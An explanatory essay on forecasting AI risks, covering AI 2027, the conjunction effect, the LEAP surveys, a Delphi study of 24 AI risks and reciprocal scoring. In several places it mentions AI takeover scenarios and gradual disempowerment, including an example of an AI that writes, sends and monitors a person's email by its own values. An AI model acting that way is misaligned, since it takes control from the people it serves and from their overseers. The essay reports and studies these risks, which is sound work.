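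*What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 narrative of the next five years, did predict a slow social harm. Its author, Daniel Kokotajlo, who was later lead author of *AI 2027*, expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda. *Introducing AI 2027* calls the narrative remarkably accurate but lists some misses. US restrictions on chip exports to China and AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy both came in late 2022, well before the predicted dates of mid-2024 and 2025. The rise in propaganda did not happen, though this is harder to check than the date of an export rule because it requires a measure and a threshold. One missed prediction is weak evidence about whether forecasters generally exaggerate slow harms, but it does show that a narrative can include them.

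### Detail and drama

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less probable. Psychologists call this the conjunction effect. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. The second group gave higher probabilities, although both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

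For any two events *A* and *B*,

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*) ≤ P(*A*)

A story with ten steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened, has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Each step seems likely, so a reader might put the whole story well above 50%. The benefits office scenario has the same weakness, because it depends on staff reducing their checks, managers cutting training and nobody maintaining the old skills elsewhere.

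However, an outcome is at least as likely as any one path to it. If a story with an 11% chance of happening ends in an AI takeover, the chance of a takeover is at least 11%, and other paths may add to it. For the same reason, events can depart from *AI 2027* without making its ending much less likely. According to The Independent, the group's December 2025 update moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, which changes the timing but does not rule out a takeover.

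Writers may also prefer sudden catastrophes because they make better stories. *AI 2027* has a race between companies, an arms race with China and an ending in which everyone may die. Gary Marcus compared it with a Netflix thriller and called its narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". But the drama could simply reflect what its writers believe. Lifland told AXRP that the story's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

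News coverage can also add drama. The Independent's headline featured a remark by Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, that unsafe AI could be the last technology humanity ever builds. Barez also told the newspaper that "the real problem from my perspective" was gradual disempowerment, in which people lose the ability to think and act for themselves. His example, which appeared near the end of the article, was an AI system that drafts an email for someone today and later writes, sends and monitors all of their email according to its own values.

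Published accounts of slow harm tend to be shorter than *AI 2027* and contain fewer dates. The table compares *AI 2027* with three accounts that differ in how people lose control.

| Scenario | What drives it | Dates | What someone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | An AI company automates its own research | 2025 to about 2030 | Test scores, revenue, computing power |
| Kasirzadeh's collapse | Several harms weaken society before a cyberattack | 2040 | Jobs lost since 2025, blackouts |
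| Davidson's case for gradual disempowerment | Customers choose AI systems that flatter them | None | The number of leading AI companies |
| Boudreaux's account in RAND's interview | People delegate many small decisions | None | Override rates, time to decide |

The comparison is a little unfair, because a team worked on *AI 2027* at length while Davidson called his text very rough notes. There is also no obvious reason why a slow scenario couldn't have dates. Someone could make predictions that readers could check, such as that by 2029 officials in a particular agency override fewer than 1% of AI recommendations, and that by 2032 the agency has stopped training people to assess claims. Such predictions may be scarce more because of who has written scenarios so far than because of the subject.

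### Connecting scenarios to questions

J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenario planning with forecasting in *A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article. To keep the forecasting questions relevant, planners first imagine several futures that differ in important ways. They then make each future testable by writing a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would give early signs that it was emerging. Forecasters estimate the answers, and planners shift their attention as the estimates change.

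The method works only if the futures lead people to expect different answers. Suppose a planner is comparing a slow loss of influence with a sudden takeover. After an answer arrives, the odds between the two stories are

new odds = old odds × P(answer | slow story) / P(answer | sudden story)

If AI revenue has a 70% chance of reaching some target in both the slow and the sudden story, reaching it doesn't change the odds between them. If override rates have a 60% chance of collapsing in the slow story and a 20% chance in the sudden one, a collapse triples the odds of the slow story. Most of the graded predictions in *AI 2027* are like the revenue question. Computing power, revenue and test scores would probably rise before either outcome, so the 65% grade is evidence about the speed of AI progress but only weak evidence about which danger people will face.

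Sarma and colleagues think officials have underused forecasts partly because a 20% chance of some event doesn't show whether a particular policy would change that chance. Their related recommendation is to ask conditional questions about how AI might develop under different investment or diplomatic choices, and to use scenario planning to find those questions. They also want governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of debating exact probabilities.

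To build such scenarios, they identify three questions on which experts disagree: whether larger versions of current AI systems will be enough for AGI, how fast AI will then spread through the economy, and how quickly AI will improve once it can do AI research. *AI 2027* is the most detailed public scenario based on one combination of answers, in which current methods lead to AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Others expect AGI to need new methods, or expect the economy to change slowly even if the technology advances quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after American factories first used it. In RAND exercises in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

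Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasts can change what they predict. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became a target that chip companies planned around. A frightening scenario could instead help prevent what it describes. If officials read about the benefits office and kept training their staff, the prediction would not come true, and a simple grade would count the successful warning as a miss.

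AI models wrote most of the review's first drafts. The human coauthors checked the citations and found that some of the cited papers did not exist. They describe the review as a synthesis of public literature and not a systematic review, so it is more useful as a guide to the debate than as independent evidence.

Like *AI 2027*, the review leaves human influence over institutions off its list of things to monitor. The list covers novel reasoning, automation of AI research, economic usefulness, investment in computing power, and capabilities relevant to national security. For economic policy, the review recommends responding to observed changes in jobs and wages while building the means to respond in advance. That would help workers who lose their jobs, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that people may have lost much of their political leverage by the time such changes are obvious. Planners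 could add override rates to the list wherever organizations record them. Agenda control would be harder to add because organizations would first have to record the options their AI systems rejected.

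## Expert judgment without a checkable outcome

Unscored elicitation means collecting expert judgments that nobody will check against an outcome. An organization with no record of the options its AI system rejected can still ask its staff whether they have fewer real choices than before, and researchers can ask experts the same kind of question about a whole society. They don't need an indicator, a deadline or a source that will report the answer, which removes most of the obstacles that keep slow harms out of forecasting questions. Plain surveys work this way, and so do Delphi studies, in which experts revise their answers after seeing the group's. Other methods score forecasters by comparing them with one another instead of with events.

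### Surveys about people's abilities

In Wave 8 of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how AI would affect the United States and the abilities of its people over the next 20 years. The table gives the share of each group that held each view.

| Expected effect of AI | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| People become better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
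| People become worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| The overall effect is somewhat or very positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

At least a quarter of the experts must have expected both worse relationships and a positive overall effect, because the two shares add up to 125.9%. A survey with only the overall question would have counted these people as optimists and missed the harm they expected. But the shares don't show how much worse anyone expected relationships to become.

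The experts were also fairly hopeful about difficult decisions, and 58.3% expected people to become better at making them. Among the public, 36.9% expected people to become better and 39% worse. It is hard to know what either group had in mind. Staff in a benefits office might decide claims more accurately with an AI system while losing the ability to judge a claim without it. A respondent could then answer "better" based on the office's results or "worse" based on the staff's own skills. If someone had to resolve the question, its wording would need to specify whether it was about results or skills.

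The institute also repeated a question from LEAP's first wave, nine months earlier. Panelists placed the AI of 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Repeating a question shows which way opinion is moving, but not whether the panel is getting closer to the truth or just following the news.

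### A Delphi study of 24 risks

The largest recent attempt to rank sudden and slow harms together is a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries who had each worked on AI risk for at least two years or made at least three substantial contributions to research on it. They answered in September 2025, and again in October and November after seeing charts of the group's ratings, other participants' anonymous comments, and AI-written summaries of those comments. In all, 214 experts completed all three rounds.

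The experts rated 24 risks over the next five years, each rating only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity. The middle level, "substantial", covers up to 99 deaths or losses of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" covers up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" covers more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. Each level also has descriptions of harms that are hard to count, such as a global collapse of democracy or authoritarian lock-in at the catastrophic level.

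Someone who puts 10 points on "minor" (level 2), 40 on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 20 on "catastrophic" gives an average severity of

0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.6

and a 20% chance of catastrophe. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if organizations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. Saeri and colleagues did not sort the risks by speed, so the last column is only a rough classification.

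| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | How the harm mostly arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | Suddenly |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | Slowly, by causing other harms |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | Suddenly |
| Centralization of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | Slowly |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Slowly |

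This ranking gives slow harms more prominence than event-based portfolios do. The experts rated the centralization of power about as severe as weapons and cyberattacks, whereas LEAP's questions on major risks covered it only through a count of authoritarian states. The ten popular platform questions from 2024 did not cover it.

But the gap between first and fifth place is only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The average also treats the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" as equal to the step from "minor" to "substantial", although the first can mean a million more deaths and the second a few dozen. This favors harms that are likely to be moderately bad over less likely but enormous ones. If these five risks are ranked by their chance of catastrophe instead, the two mostly sudden ones come first and centralization of power comes third. That order is uncertain too, because the 95% intervals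 for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and centralization of power (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap heavily.

The experts also rated the risks assuming that organizations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. Three were at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two were at 11% (inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power). Three of the five develop slowly. One expert called the centralization of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", and Saeri and colleagues cite the argument from *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI weakens people's leverage as workers, consumers and voters.

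The numbers only weakly support the idea that slow risks are harder to reduce. The chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks fell by about 43%, from 21% to 12%, while the chance from the centralization of power fell by about 39%, from 18% to 11%. The chance from competition, which is also a structural problem, fell by more than half, from about 17% to 7%.

### Where the Delphi study places gradual disempowerment

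The closest of the 24 risks to gradual disempowerment is "loss of human agency and autonomy", in which people delegate important decisions to AI or AI systems make decisions that reduce human control. It was not among the five most severe risks, although 127 of the experts said they knew about it. They may think it is less dangerous than the others. But the five-year period leaves little time for a process that might take decades, and the ten areas of harm on the severity scale do not include loss of influence itself, so an expert would have to express it as damage to rights or democracy.

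Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to choose up to three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by centralization of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the leading risk got only about twice that. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment could have chosen loss of agency, centralization of power, overreliance on AI, or the devaluation of human effort. Splitting the vote among these risks may have lowered each one's rank.

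Overreliance ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more striking, or that the severity scale misses part of what worries them. The definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, which are close to the harm that 68.4% of LEAP's experts expect. The two panels considered different periods, but their results are consistent if experts think this harm is likely but won't kill people or cost billions. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the severity thresholds may be easier to imagine for security threats than for gradual social and economic change. The scale used in a survey can therefore bias its results against gradual harms.

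After three rounds of discussion, most experts expected at least substantial harm, but they still differed sharply on the chance of catastrophe. They disagreed more about misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and the centralization of power than about risks such as cybercrime, where they have past cases to start from.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring is an attempt to reward careful answers when no outcome will arrive. It is a form of intersubjective scoring, which means scoring forecasters on how well they predict other people's judgments instead of events. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe a procedure that works roughly as follows:

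1. The organizer recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two independent teams.
2. Members of each team research the question and share what they find. Each then predicts the median forecast of the other team.
3. The organizer calculates both medians and rewards each forecaster for being close to the other team's. The penalty grows with the square of the distance.
4. The medians become the answer to the original question.

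Suppose the question is how likely it is that people in 2040 will be unable to take back public services from AI. If Team B's median is 12%, a member of Team A who answered 15% has a squared error of 0.0009, and one who answered 40% has a squared error of 0.0784. Both learn their scores within days, and nobody has to decide in 2040 what "unable" means.

The hope is that forecasters who expect the other team to look for the truth will do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

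Karger and colleagues tested this in two studies. In the first study, they randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary scoring against outcomes, or to a control group that expected neither kind of score. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. In the second study, two teams of highly accurate forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams' forecasts converged, and Karger and colleagues say the resulting policy recommendations hold up in hindsight.

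The first study is the stronger evidence because it includes a comparison with real outcomes, which also meant it had to use questions that could resolve. It shows that people can forecast well while trying to predict each other, at least when the truth can be found out. Nobody has shown that this works for the state of human influence in 2040, and testing it would require knowing the answer, which the method is supposed to do without.

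Reciprocal scoring can also help estimate causal effects, which ordinary conditional forecasts don't establish. To estimate the effect of a mask mandate, Karger and colleagues would ask how many people would die without it, and how many would die if the government introduced it immediately and everything else stayed the same at first. Nobody can observe both worlds, so an ordinary platform could not score the difference. Researchers could use the same design to ask how much a law requiring agencies to keep training human staff would reduce the chance of disempowerment.

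### When agreement is not accuracy

Forecasters can also agree on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. A lazy answer is zero, a quick internet search suggests 100 million, and serious modeling suggests 500 million. The three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number, and the prize is the same whether they all write zero or all spend weeks on a model. Each answer is an equilibrium, meaning that once everyone has settled on it, nobody can gain by changing theirs alone.

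Karger and colleagues rule out the bad equilibria by assuming that Anna always works hard, that Bob and Charlie know at least one person in the tournament does, and that everyone believes people who work hard will reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie then have to work hard to match Anna, so 500 million is the only equilibrium answer left.

The assumption that hard work leads forecasters to the same answer is doubtful for gradual disempowerment. Tom Davidson disagrees with *Gradual Disempowerment* about whether it is likely without misaligned AI, though both positions rest on careful thought. A forecaster trying to match the other team's forecast, and expecting both views on that team, would aim for a point between them. The two teams might then agree closely on a number that few people on either team believed.

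Private information is another difficulty. Suppose a forecaster has read an important article in a language that few others know. If the other team won't find it, she does better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues propose large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article independently, the chance that they all miss it is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

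so she should use it. But evidence of a slow harm may be much harder to find. An official might know that nobody in her office has overruled its AI system for a year. If each person on the other team has only a 1% chance of learning this, the chance that they all miss it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. She then has a reason to leave out the kind of local knowledge that a forecast of slow harm needs.

The most serious risk is that the two teams share an error. Suppose the best available evidence supports a 30% chance of some slow harm, but nearly everyone on both teams says 5%. A forecaster who also says 5% gets a perfect score, and one who says 30% has a squared error of 0.0625. The better forecaster could therefore improve their score by copying the others. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another, since superforecasters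 have been well calibrated on many kinds of question. However, those records come mostly from questions that resolved quickly. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute has also said that typical experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress, and both teams could easily share an error like that.

In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scores a "silver standard" and would trust them only where they reduce random variation, reduce bias or help predict things that someone can check. They also propose "shadowing", which pairs a long-run question that will eventually resolve with a reciprocal question about the same subject. Forecasters get one score now, based on the other team's forecasts, and another decades later, based on the outcome. Shadowing would work for labor's share of income in 2040, but forecasts of human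 influence over institutions might never get the second score.

### Markets that settle on their own forecasts

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have people make their forecasts one after another instead of in two teams. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. Everyone except a few participants then receives a payment based on how well their forecast matches the final one. If *p* is a person's forecast and *q* is the final forecast, the score is

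Score = *q* × ln(*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln(1 − *p*)

Scores are zero or negative, and higher is better. If the final forecast is 20%, someone who said 20% scores −0.50, while someone who said 50% scores −0.69 and someone who said 5% scores −0.64. People therefore do best by reporting what they expect the final forecast to be.

Srinivasan and colleagues treat the final forecast as a reasonable stand-in for the truth, because the last forecaster can see the earlier forecasts and also has their own information. This is more plausible when each person knows something different. If ten people have each visited a different government office to see how staff use AI, the tenth forecast can draw on all ten visits, but if all ten have only read the same two papers, the last person is hardly better informed than the first.

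*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews such methods and calls the word "market" misleading here, because participants deal only with an automated market maker and are in effect taking turns predicting their peers. The review is more skeptical of an ordinary market that pays out on its own closing price. Traders in such a market would be buying an asset whose only value is what others will pay for it, which is a bubble. Researchers once ran a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, and it predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organizers paid traders on the final prices. According to the review, this is not evidence that markets paying out on their own prices work, because the traders had expected to be paid on the real results.

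### The dispute over LEAP's progress scenarios

LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress already depends on other people's judgments, because panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. Even the Forecasting Research Institute, which organizes LEAP, first misreported the experts' average of 23% for rapid progress as a probability.

The blogger titotal, who worked through the error in detail, distinguishes three questions: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" as its most common answer, and how many panelists will choose "rapid". LEAP used the third, but the institute's main text described the first and a footnote described the second.

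The answers can differ a lot. titotal imagines someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. This person thinks the panel would choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress was rapid and 20% if it wasn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%

even though the person's own probability is 23%. For the share of panelists, the best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose that 80% of panelists would choose "rapid" if it happened and 10% if it didn't. With squared errors, which LEAP uses, the best answer is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, or about 26%. With absolute errors, it is 10%. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and the scenarios alone filled more than three pages. One superforecaster on the panel later said that he had misread the question.

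The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress, but it defended the question itself. In 2030, people may disagree about which scenario came true, so a direct question about progress could not show which forecasters were accurate, whereas predictions of how the panel will vote can be checked against the count. Ezra Karger, who works on LEAP, gives the example of Bob, who will say that progress is rapid whatever happens. Bob's own opinion is useless, but he can still usefully predict what his colleagues will say, and that prediction can be scored. Karger also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, which rest on several kinds of evidence.

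titotal accepts that the rest of the report stands and that scoreable questions are valuable, but replies that one number can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone might answer 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not and the panel will recognize it. Another person might think the panelists will choose at random. The proposed solution is to ask for the probability of each scenario first, and then ask what the panel will say, both overall and if the forecaster turns out to be right. The first answer gives the expert's opinion, and the organizers can score at least some of the others.

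Separating these answers would matter even more for gradual disempowerment, because people might lose influence without noticing. Suppose a forecaster gives disempowerment by 2040 a 40% chance. She thinks only 30% of the panel would recognize it if it happened, and that 10% would report it even if it hadn't. Her best prediction for the panel is

0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 10% = 18%

The 18% is so low in large part because she expects people to miss the harm, so a reader who saw only that figure might be wrongly reassured.

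### Calibration, effort and advocacy

Without outcomes, researchers can't tell whether events that experts give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. The Delphi study's probabilities look high next to some others. LEAP's median expert forecasts imply a chance of roughly 16% that AI will cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone a 21% chance by September 2030. Their definition of catastrophe includes harms to rights and democracy and does not require a single event. The 21% is also an average, which a few very high answers can raise. These differences could explain the gap, but the Delphi experts could also have overestimated the risk. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

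Part of the Delphi study can be checked in 2030 by counting deaths and estimating losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic, which implies an expected total of at least 1.8 catastrophes. If none occurred, that would be some evidence against the experts, but not strong evidence, because the risks are related and might all happen or all fail to happen together. An expert could also say that a catastrophe had occurred in something nobody measured, such as democratic norms.

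Summaries of the results can easily lose the uncertainty about calibration. Saeri and colleagues write in a footnote that the percentages describe expert belief rather than real-world frequencies, and that 10% is only a reference level for comparing risks. But MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's own summary, states in a headline that 18 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. It adds that such a level would be intolerable under most established risk management frameworks, a comparison that treats the experts' beliefs as measured risks.

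Scoring also encourages effort. The best evidence is from the first study of reciprocal scoring, where a control group that expected no score of either kind made less accurate forecasts. The Delphi experts had other reasons to take care, since they were judging their own subjects and colleagues would read their anonymous comments. But to save time, the organizers filled in each person's earlier answers in later rounds, so experts could leave them unchanged without thinking again.

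Advocacy is harder to control. An expert who thinks the world neglects their subject can raise its rating, and may do so sincerely after years of reading about it. Only 34 people in the Delphi study claimed expertise in environmental harm, and their ratings made it one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with safeguards. They may be right, since they know the subject best. Panels of specialists in gradual disempowerment or AI takeover would have the same problem. Anonymous answers make it easier to disagree with famous colleagues, but experts still face no penalty for exaggerating.

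Reciprocal scoring would discourage exaggeration only if the experts expected the other team to be more moderate. Two teams of environmental specialists might both give high ratings and score well. An organizer could instead have specialists in each risk predict the median rating from a well-briefed team of people who work on other risks. Specialists who exaggerated would lose points, but so would those who were right about something the other team had failed to understand.
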